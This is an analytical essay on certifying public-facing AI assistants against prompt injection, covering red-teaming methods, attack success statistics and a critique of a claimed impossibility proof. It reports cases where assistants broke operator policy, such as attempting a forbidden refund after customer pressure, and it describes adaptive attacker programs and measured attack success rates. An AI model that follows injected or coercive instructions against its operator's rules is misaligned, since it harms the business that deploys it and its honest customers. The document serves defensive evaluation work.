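# Can adversarial testing certify that public-facing AI assistants resist prompt injection?

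## What it would mean to certify an assistant against prompt injection

Today's customer-service assistants are large language models (programs trained to continue text) that companies have connected to their own records and payment systems and opened to the public. Many of them issue refunds, change the email address on an account, or help decide insurance claims. Prompt injection is text that makes such a system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company that deploys the assistant and sets its rules). Attackers have already taken over people's accounts through Meta's support assistant. One response is to attack an assistant before launch and certify it if it resists the attacks. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the certificate is supposed to mean.

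Suppose a retailer's written policy lets its assistant refund up to $200 if the order belongs to the customer, is less than 30 days old, and either arrived damaged or never arrived. The assistant has one million conversations a month. In 1,000 of them, which we call hostile, the customer wants money the policy doesn't allow. The other 999,000 are honest.

### One stream of text

The retailer writes its conditions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's messages. It also gives the model two tools, which are functions the model can call. One looks up an order and the other pays a refund. When a customer writes, the model reads the system prompt and the conversation so far, then produces either a reply or a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call, adds the result to the text, and returns it all to the model for the next step. The US standards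 agency, NIST (2025), calls a system that loops in this way an agent.

The model receives all of this through a single channel, though from outside it looks like several. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, shows how the software flattens system, user and assistant messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), with special markers where each speaker begins. Developers train models to give those markers weight. OpenAI, for example, assigns each instruction an authority level and instructs its models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. But models learn this priority in training, and no mechanism inside them enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from the marker around it.

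Database programmers had a problem like this in the 1990s, when attackers learned to type commands into form fields meant for names. The fix was a kind of query that keeps command and data apart, so the database can never run a customer's name as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between command and data.

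### Injecting, jailbreaking and lying

Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the assistant's user, such as a customer who enters text made to look like a new refund rule. Indirect injection is contained in material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. Direct injection is the main concern for a refund desk, since it's the customer who stands to gain.

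Not everyone defines prompt injection this way. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, written for the general public, limits the term to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, applies it to any untrusted text that tries to override instructions. A certificate based on the narrower definition would exclude all 1,000 of the retailer's hostile conversations.

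Jailbreaking means getting forbidden content out of a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) has complained that people keep calling this "prompt injection", but OWASP, a security nonprofit, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its risk catalogue entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. The two overlap somewhat, because a jailbreak can also make a model ignore its system prompt. Still, a retailer that buys a test made up of weapons questions learns little about how its assistant handles refunds.

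Customers can also lie to an assistant, as they do to clerks, for example by saying that a parcel they received never came. In principle, an injection changes which rule the assistant follows, while a lie changes the facts to which the assistant applies the rule. This distinction is harder to draw when the attacker is the customer, because a service assistant is supposed to act on what customers tell it. If a customer falsely says that a manager has approved an exception, the customer is lying about a fact, but an assistant that accepts the lie has also dropped one of its operator's rules at the customer's request.

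Researchers who simulate dishonest customers work mostly in this middle ground. In one example from *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), the attacker pretends to have bought travel insurance in order to cancel a flight that the airline's policy doesn't let them cancel. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need to lie. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a customer who insisted on having a credit-card purchase refunded to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, attempted the refund although its system prompt forbade it.

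OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering indirect injection. The most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use. Detecting one becomes as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds, and whose employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker.

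For a certificate, it is more useful to ask what the assistant could have checked than to sort attempts into lies and injections, which is probably wasted effort. If a customer says a 90-day-old order dates from last week, the assistant can check the order record, so a refund is a failure whatever the customer typed. If the customer says a lamp arrived cracked and no record confirms or contradicts it, an assistant that gives a refund has followed its rules, and the problem is the retailer's policy.

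### Attacking the assistant on purpose

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system, by hand or by program, to find failures. The easiest version is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written before the testers have seen the system. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), for example, provides 100 attack scripts for customer service, covering ten common situations such as refunds and account recovery. A fixed list is easy to reuse and lets a buyer compare two assistants on the same attacks. However, it can't adapt when the assistant refuses, and it quickly becomes outdated as attacks and defences change.

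An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier replies, and programs can now do this. Usually, one model writes the attacks, the target receives them, and a judge's verdict on each attempt guides the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built an attacker of this type with a library of more than 200 strategies. It learns from its failures using a judge that checks the outcome in a simulated system, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through.

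Adaptive attackers vary in how much they adapt, however. The simulated customer of Nakash and colleagues adjusts within a conversation but carries nothing over to the next one, although a real cheat surely would. Attackers also differ in what they know. Nakash and colleagues let their attacker read the company's policy and plan around it. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hides the policy, the system prompt and the tool definitions, so the attacker has to find a retail assistant's limits by talking to it. Shops tend to publish their refund conditions, so the informed attacker seems the better model for the retailer here.

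The remaining option is to use human testers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Human testers invent attacks that programs don't, but their effort is uneven, and a few skilled entrants had an outsized influence on the contest's results.

Whoever runs the test should attack the same system that customers will use. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to tailor the attacks to the business and to send them through the production filters, using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. They should also repeat each attack, because a model's output can vary from run to run, and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. A test of the model alone leaves out most of these conditions, so its result doesn't obviously apply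 to the retailer's assistant.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Both halves of that fraction need some care.

Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant takes the specific unauthorised action the attacker wanted, so an assistant that merely botches the job still passes. Hashemi Rad and colleagues use a wider test. They count a failure if the assistant calls a forbidden tool or if the database at the end of the conversation differs from the state that correct handling would have left. In some of their cases, the simulated customer eventually gives up on the improper request and asks for something the policy allows. An assistant that keeps refusing at that point fails this test, though it would pass the one used by Nakash and colleagues.

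The narrower definition seems right for a certificate about refunds, provided that the testers also report how the assistant treats honest customers, because an assistant that refuses everybody has an attack success rate of zero. If an assistant turned away 1% of the retailer's honest conversations, it would turn away 9,990 a month, about ten times the number of hostile ones. Hashemi Rad and colleagues guard against this by pairing each hostile task, such as a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address without the required approval, with at least one legitimate task, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account.

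The judge can be a program, a person or another model. When the harm is a changed record, a program can compare the records, leaving little room for dispute. Hashemi Rad and colleagues use a language model only to decide whether differently worded free-text fields state the same facts. Harm done in words is harder to score. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of simulated calls to a banking assistant, grades leaked information as well as the actions taken, the state of the accounts and the final disposition of the case. Dziemian and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack had also stayed hidden from the user, so in most scenarios they combined a programmatic check of the tool calls with a model that scored the final reply from 0 to 10. They based the pass mark of 7 on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

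The denominator can move the result just as much. Participants in that contest made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. (Dziemian and colleagues publish the rate per attempt.)

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate for a chat window that anyone can reopen is close to meaningless without the number of attempts, k. The success rate within k attempts is the chance of at least one success in k tries. Nakash and colleagues estimate it by running each attack n times, counting the c runs that succeed, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four runs succeeds, the estimated rate is 25% for a single attempt and 50% within two attempts.

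### Three claims a certificate could make

The most ambitious claim, the no-attack-works claim, is that no input can make the assistant break a given rule. Testing can refute this with one successful attack but can't establish it, because the untried inputs always vastly outnumber the tried ones. Establishing it would take a proof about either the model or the software around it. Even a leading developer doesn't offer a proof about the model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, writing about its browser agent, said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C tells buyers to beware of products whose sellers claim to stop it. For a few rules, a proof about the software is easy. If the refund tool itself rejects any amount above $200, no text can produce a $201 payment, whatever the model does.

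A bounded-rate claim is the more modest claim that attacks of a described kind and effort succeed less often than a given rate, with a given confidence. Adversarial testing is well suited to supporting this kind of claim. The evidence has to include enough attempts on the production configuration, a written account of what the attackers knew and how long they tried, and a measured error rate for the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that wrongly counts one in a hundred failed attacks as a success roughly doubles the measured rate.

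Suppose the retailer gets such a certificate at 1%, and it holds. Ten hostile conversations a month then end in a wrongful refund. If each yields one payment, the retailer loses at most $2,000, which it can probably accept. The weak point is the assumption that next month's hostile customers will resemble the testers. NIST warns that evaluations may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that each result describes a particular moment. A customer who finds an attack that works can also tell others.

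Under a bounded-loss claim, the damage cannot exceed a given limit whatever the model outputs, so the success rate of attacks no longer matters. The natural starting point is David C's worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. Most of the evidence then concerns ordinary code, and testers can gather it without using the model, by sending improper calls straight to the refund system, as OWASP recommends. A rule that exists only in the system prompt gives no protection against such an attacker. In the PayPal case, a check of the order's state outside the model blocked the refund that the model would have made.

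A cap of $200 per refund does not limit the loss per conversation to $200 if one conversation can trigger fifty refunds. With a further limit of one refund per conversation, the 1,000 hostile conversations cost at most $200,000 a month, but that figure still relies on the guess that only one conversation in a thousand is hostile. A cap on the month's total payout removes the need for that guess, but honest customers may be refused refunds near the end of a month with many attacks. Code can enforce these limits by counting dollars, but it is much less clear what the corresponding limit would be for a tool that changes the email address on an account, where a single wrong call can give a stranger control of the account.

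## What a run of failed attacks shows statistically

To support a bounded-rate claim, testers attack the retailer's assistant n times and use a formula to turn the number of successes into an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed. Even if all n attacks fail, the limit stays above zero, because a vulnerable assistant can pass a short test by luck.

### The limit when no attack succeeds

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, for example, 300 attempts would all fail about 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run of n attempts would have had exactly a 5% chance:

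(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% describes the method, in that testers who always use it will set the limit below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

If x attempts succeed, the limit is the rate at which x or fewer successes would have had a 5% chance. That means solving

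Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x

for p, which any statistics package will do. Statisticians call the answer the Clopper–Pearson limit, and they call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The more familiar bell-curve approximation breaks down when successes are rare.

| Attempts | Limit if none succeeds | Limit if one succeeds | Limit if five succeed |
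|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0016% | 0.0035% |

A certificate can allow some successful attacks, because one success in about 4,700 attempts supports the same one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.1% as none in 3,000. A two-sided 95% interval, which some software reports, puts 2.5% in each tail and raises the zero-success limit to about 3.7/n, so a certificate should include the type of limit used.

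A small test with no successful attacks can be weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the formula above, that result is compatible with success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

### A clean year at the refund desk

The retailer's 1,000 hostile conversations a month come to 12,000 a year. If 300 test attacks all fail, the limit still allows about 119 wrongful refunds a year. If 3,000 all fail, it allows 12, or $2,400 at $200 each. A retailer that only wants to keep its losses small could reasonably stop testing there.

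A business that wants no wrongful refunds at all needs far more testing. For a 95% chance that all 12,000 attacks fail, (1 − p)^12,000 must be at least 0.95, so p can't exceed about 4.3 in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 700,000 test attacks without a single success. Even for a 50% chance of a year with no successful attacks, p must be below about 58 in a million, which takes about 52,000 failed test attacks to show. For a business of any size, a 95% chance of no successful attacks in a given period requires about 58 times as many test attacks, all failing, as there will be real attacks in that period. A 50% chance requires a little over four times as many.

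These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the worst rate compatible with the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, instead averaged over all possible rates, starting from a mathematical representation of complete ignorance. In their calculation, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. A clean run therefore gives even odds of another of the same length. If we count attempts instead of hours, the retailer would need 12,000 clean attempts for an even chance of a clean year and 228,000 for a 95% chance. The two approaches differ by a factor of three or four here. The pessimistic one seems the better choice for a certificate, because the buyer bears the loss if the certificate is wrong.

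Either calculation gives a feasible number of attempts. The assistant handles a million conversations a month, so 700,000 test conversations are less than a month's traffic, and a program could write the attacks. It is much harder to make each attempt an independent piece of evidence.

### Attempts that resemble each other

Suppose the retailer hires 60 testers, each of whom tries 100 attacks, and all 6,000 fail. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 0.05%. But one tester's attacks tend to be similar. Someone who likes to impersonate managers will do so repeatedly, and if the first few attempts fail, the rest probably will too.

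Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They usually correct for it by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per tester, and ρ is the intra-tester correlation, which is 0 if one tester's results are no more alike than results from different testers and 1 if each tester's results are all the same. With 100 attempts per tester and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 6,000 attempts then give about as much information as 550 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.05% to 0.54%.

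Asking the same people to work longer hardly helps. One tester's attacks, however many, count as at most 1/ρ independent attempts. That limit is ten in this example, so 60 testers provide the equivalent of at most 600. To reach the equivalent of 700,000 independent attempts, the retailer would need about 76,000 testers making 100 tries each.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. A test in which every attack fails can't check it, because the results don't show whether one tester's attempts resemble each other more than they resemble other testers' attempts. The figure has to come from an earlier test in which some attacks worked. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a few skilled entrants had an outsized influence, which suggests that the correlation among human attackers is well above zero.

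Automated attackers have the same weakness, since they often produce many variants of one idea. Anthropic gave a program 200 attempts to refine its indirect injections against Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) while the model operated a computer. No attack worked when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. Anthropic's published 200-attempt percentages for this test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably 14 scenarios and up to 2,800 attempts. If those attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.11% per attempt. If each scenario is treated as a single observation, the attacker would eventually succeed in at most 19% of similar scenarios. The 19% limit is more relevant to a buyer who wants to know how the model would do in a new scenario.

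*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that testers report confidence intervals and how varied their attempts were. That seems like the minimum for a certificate. If testers don't report variety, a reader can't tell whether 6,000 attempts were all different attacks or 60 attacks repeated with different punctuation.

### Customers who don't attack like testers

Independence isn't enough if the testers attack differently from the customers. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to infer a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. They were writing about software whose users mostly weren't trying to make it fail.

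If 1% of the retailer's hostile customers use a trick that no tester tried, and it works half the time, they will get 60 wrongful refunds a year. Another million failed attacks of the kind already tested wouldn't reduce that number, because the limit only covers attacks drawn from the same source as the test.

The mix of attacks affects the measured success rate. The security firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks that have worked against several models. Anthropic reports that all success rates rose when Gray Swan added direct injection and jailbreaking to a set that had contained only indirect injection. The 129 browser scenarios with no successful attacks tested text hidden in web pages, so they provide very little evidence about attacks that a customer types to a refund desk.

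Drawing test attacks from logs of real hostile conversations is probably the retailer's best available approach, though logs only describe past customers. Real attacks are also correlated, because customers share tricks that work. For the same average number of wrongful refunds, the retailer would then see more years with none and a few years with a great many, which makes last year's record a less reliable guide to the next.

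### Mistakes by the judge, and repairs

When a test records no successes, the danger is that the judge missed some. If it misses a share m of them at random, the upper limit on the success rate after n attempts becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing one in five raises the limit after 3,000 attempts from 0.10% to 0.125%, which is tolerable. It is more serious if the judge never recognises one kind of failure, such as a refund paid as store credit, because the test then hasn't covered that kind at all.

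False alarms create extra checking. In a test of 700,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one failed attack in 10,000 will report about 70 successes, and somebody has to look at each of them before the retailer can say that none was real. Anthropic says the model that graded its browser tests catches nearly every success but may raise false alarms. For a zero-success claim, false alarms are a safer kind of error than missed successes, provided that the checking is honest.

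When the harm is in the text a model produces, the measured success rate can also depend on the choice of judge. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran the same attack method against the same model and scored the results with two automated judges. The success rate within 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

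If an attack succeeds, the retailer will want to fix the assistant and carry on. Strictly, though, the repaired assistant is a new system, so the count of failed attacks goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of debugging assume every repair works, although a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. The case for restarting the count looks even stronger for a language model, because a sentence added to the system prompt becomes part of the input for every later reply and can affect replies unrelated to the failure that prompted it.

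Restarting the count isn't sufficient either, unless the testers also report the counts they abandoned. Suppose attacks on an assistant succeed 1.5% of the time, and its owner makes a useless repair after each success and starts again. Each new count has about a 1% chance of reaching 300 failed attacks in a row, which would support an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. On average, the owner will get such a run after about 6,100 attempts and 90 repairs, and an automated attacker can make that many attempts quickly. A certificate that mentions only the final 300 attempts would report them accurately but set the limit too low. *EvalSafetyGap* asks testers to state what they do when an attack succeeds early, and this problem is a good reason to require it.

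### Trying again

The calculation so far assumes that each hostile customer makes one attempt. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the textbook chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula holds if all cases are equally hard, or if every try meets a fresh case drawn at random, which is why the calculation for 12,000 different customers could use an average rate. A customer who comes back ten times about the same order meets the same case each time, so the second condition fails.

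The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes Anthropic's chart for the model, in which prompt-injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one try, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The textbook formula, which assumes that every try has an independent 4.7% chance of success, gives 38% within ten tries and 99% within a hundred. Over a third of the cases withstood a hundred tries, compared with the fewer than 1% that the formula predicts.

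Differences in difficulty between cases can explain the gap. If 63% of the cases can be broken, each with a 7.5% chance per try, and the other 37% can't be broken at all, the success rate is 4.7% at one try, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Real cases surely have more than two levels of difficulty, but the mechanism is the same. Attacks break the easy cases early and the remaining ones are harder than average, so extrapolating from the average success rate at one try overstates how many cases further tries will break.

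The formula overestimates the attack success rate at ten tries for all five models in the chart. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it gives 74%, but the measured rate was 61%. It also overestimates for the newer Opus 5, whose rates are much lower. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports 0.2% at one try and 2.0% within 15. The formula is also too high when the attacker adapts. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker that refined its injections against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time at one attempt and 10% within 200, where the formula gives 45%.

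This is less comforting than it sounds, because in the two-group picture a customer with a breakable case is almost certain to succeed within a hundred tries. The 63% mostly measures how many cases are breakable. If the refund assistant's weak point were orders split across two parcels, for example, nearly every patient cheat with such an order would get paid. An overall average would hide this, so the retailer needs results case by case.

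A reader also has to check whether "success over k tries" means that at least one attempt worked or that all k did. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, because the paper is about how reliably jailbreaks work from run to run. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working every time. A certificate for a refund desk should report the at-least-once figure, because a cheat needs only one payment.

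### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers argued about this long before language models, mostly over aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked through a typical requirement for flight control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a decent estimate of the failure rate.

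Measuring how fast a program improves as its programmers remove bugs, and then extending the trend, does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. The trend suggested that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take around 340,000 years of running the program.

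Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In the testing of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That is less than a fourfold improvement for nearly twelve times as much testing. Red teams would probably see a similar pattern, finding the crude attacks in the first week and then very little for a long time.

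For the refund desk, however, a rate of 4.3 successes per million hostile conversations, with between one and two such conversations an hour, falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the flight-control target would take only 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for flight control, whose computers handle ten or more inputs a second. They add that someone must decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The exception seems to fit a refund assistant much better, as long as a program can judge the answers. Testing time, which made the flight-control case hopeless, is therefore not the retailer's obstacle.

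Experience with other products is weaker evidence than it seems. If a supplier's last nine assistants all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the tenth a 91% chance of meeting its own. This assumes the tenth is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

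Adding a second safeguard helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose the assistant and a separate filter each miss 1% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, one attack in 10,000 would get past both. But experiments with separately written versions of the same program found that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the difficulty of the inputs. An input that defeats one version is probably hard, so it is more likely to defeat the other. A company using both safeguards would therefore have to test them together.

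According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

If the attack success rates that matter are too low to measure directly, a smaller test may still be able to predict them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to do this by getting more information from each attempt. A model's replies vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working on another run. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it can differ enormously among attacks that all failed.

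To forecast the worst query among n, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They use only the ten highest scores and calculate the share of all queries that lies above each one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods, suggests that the logarithm of this share should fall in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The researchers extend this line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and that score is their forecast for the worst query.

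Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

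For a refund desk, the more useful forecast is of aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds when each runs once. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed, because many small chances add up. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20. An error of that size would turn an expected 12 wrongful refunds a year into about 240, or into fewer than one. Such forecasts are too rough to set a numerical limit in a certificate, but they could warn the retailer that a test with no successful attacks came close to having one.

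The method also needs access that many operators lack. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular forbidden answer from the model's own word-by-word probabilities, which a retailer that rents its model may not be able to see. The retailer could instead run every attack many times and count the successes, as the researchers did in a smaller trial with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. But if no attack succeeds, the retailer has no data to fit a line to.

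The method's most important assumption is that deployment brings more queries of the same kind as the test. Jones and colleagues say that their adversaries don't adapt, and that they didn't study what happens when the queries change. Their forecast accounts for the small size of a test, but not for customers who attack in ways the testers never thought of.

Software testers who use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs, estimate what they have missed in a different way. They sort the program's responses into types, count the types seen exactly once, and divide that count by the number of inputs. The result, called the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next input will produce a new type of response. If 10,000 attacks on the refund assistant produced 40 sequences of tool calls that each occurred only once, the chance of a new sequence on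 the next attack would be about 0.4%. Most new sequences would be harmless, so this is a rough ceiling on the chance that the next attack will reveal an undiscovered kind of failure, provided that every such failure would show up as a new sequence. A wrongful refund may use exactly the same calls as a proper one, in which case the types must also include the facts of the order. The estimate also assumes a fixed source of inputs, an assumption that fails when a fuzzer or an attacker learns from earlier results.

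Feng and colleagues study the other kind of extrapolation, from a few tries per case to many. Estimating each case's success rate from 100 tries and applying the textbook formula to each case separately avoids treating all cases as equally hard, but it errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating how often attacks will succeed. A case that never broke in 100 tries gets a rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it never will. In 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, this approach's predictions of the success rate within 1,000 tries were off by 12 percentage points on average, and were nearly always too low.

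Their own method, SABER, assumes that attack success rates across the cases follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of unbroken cases shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of tries N grows, with α estimated from the small test. If 20% of cases were still unbroken after 100 tries and α were 0.4, about 8% would be unbroken after 1,000. SABER cut the average error to 1.7 points. They also found that an attack that does better than another on one try can do worse over several. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a method that makes random changes to spelling and capitals started behind a trained attacker but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Comparing two assistants on single attempts could mislead a buyer in the same way.

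The results are impressive, but the models were weak enough that attacks eventually succeeded in 72% to 100% of cases, and the forecasts extended only ten times beyond the data. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted numbers apply to one set of queries and one attack method, and may change if either does. The forecasts may not be as accurate for an assistant that fails once in 100,000 attempts.

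For Opus 4.5, the predicted success rate of a longer attack depends heavily on the assumed curve. A Beta distribution with α = 0.37 and β = 7.5 matches the measured rates at one try and at a hundred, but gives 28% at ten, where the measured rate is 33.6%. It predicts that attackers would break 84% of the cases within 1,000 tries. A two-group model, in which 37% of the cases are unbreakable, fits all three measurements and predicts 63% however long the attackers keep going. Its better fit doesn't prove that those cases are unbreakable, because a case that breaks once in a thousand tries will usually look unbreakable after a hundred. To find out, testers would have to keep attacking the unbroken cases.

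## Proofs that no fixed set of safeguards stops every prompt

A test can't cover attacks that nobody thought of, however many attempts it includes. A mathematical proof might cover them, because it can deal with every possible prompt at once. Most proofs in this area are meant to show that some guarantee is impossible. If one of them applied to the retailer's assistant, nobody could honestly certify that it resists every attack.

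The most prominent proof comes from NIST, which announced in June 2026 that its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that, whatever guardrails a developer builds, some prompt can get past them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the claim the next day. Vassilev's mathematics is mostly sound, but the conclusion NIST announced doesn't follow from it.

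### Vassilev's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy. NIST's page for the article links to a preprint, Vassilev (2025), which contains the proof described here.

An organisation adopts a policy, Π, that sorts prompts into those the system processes and those it blocks as unacceptable. The set Γ contains all the blocked prompts. A checker represents all the system's guardrails together, from training-data cleaning to output filters. It takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

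Vassilev first argues that Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, and an attacker could make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence. The new prompt would be just as unacceptable, so it would also belong to Γ, which is a contradiction.

The main theorem is that for every checker there is a truth that the checker can't verify, whatever proof it receives. This adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which is about the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random characters usually need a program about as long as the text itself, because they have no pattern to exploit. A fixed checker can never prove that a particular string needs a program longer than a certain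 length, although almost all strings do.

To see why, consider the programs that are at most one million bits long. There are only finitely many, and each prints at most one string. Since Γ is infinite, infinitely many of its prompts can be printed only by programs longer than a million bits.

A program can go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof that printing it takes a program of more than a million bits. Writing the number one million takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same whatever number we choose. Suppose the whole program is 50,000 bits long. If the search succeeded, this program would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of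 them are true.

From this Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

### The missing step

The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the system lets it through. Every prompt in the proof also comes from Γ, so the policy already blocks it.

Suppose the retailer's assistant blocks every message that contains a digit. There are infinitely many such messages, so the theorem applies, and some of them can be produced only by long programs, though no checker can prove this. But no message with a digit gets through, because software can find a digit by reading the message once. An assistant that blocks every message is an even simpler counterexample, because it meets all of Vassilev's conditions and no attack works on it.

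Redefining Γ as the set of prompts that the system ought to block, whether or not it does, would strengthen the argument that Γ is infinite, since a harmful request stays harmful after someone adds a sentence to it. But the theorem would then have no connection with what the system actually blocks. The search program also has to go through the members of Γ, so some program must be able to list them. Running that program until a given prompt appears would prove that the prompt belongs to Γ. Vassilev's own example of a truth for the checker is that a particular prompt is adversarial and unacceptable. Every true statement of that kind would therefore have a proof, so the theorem needs the statement about program length instead.

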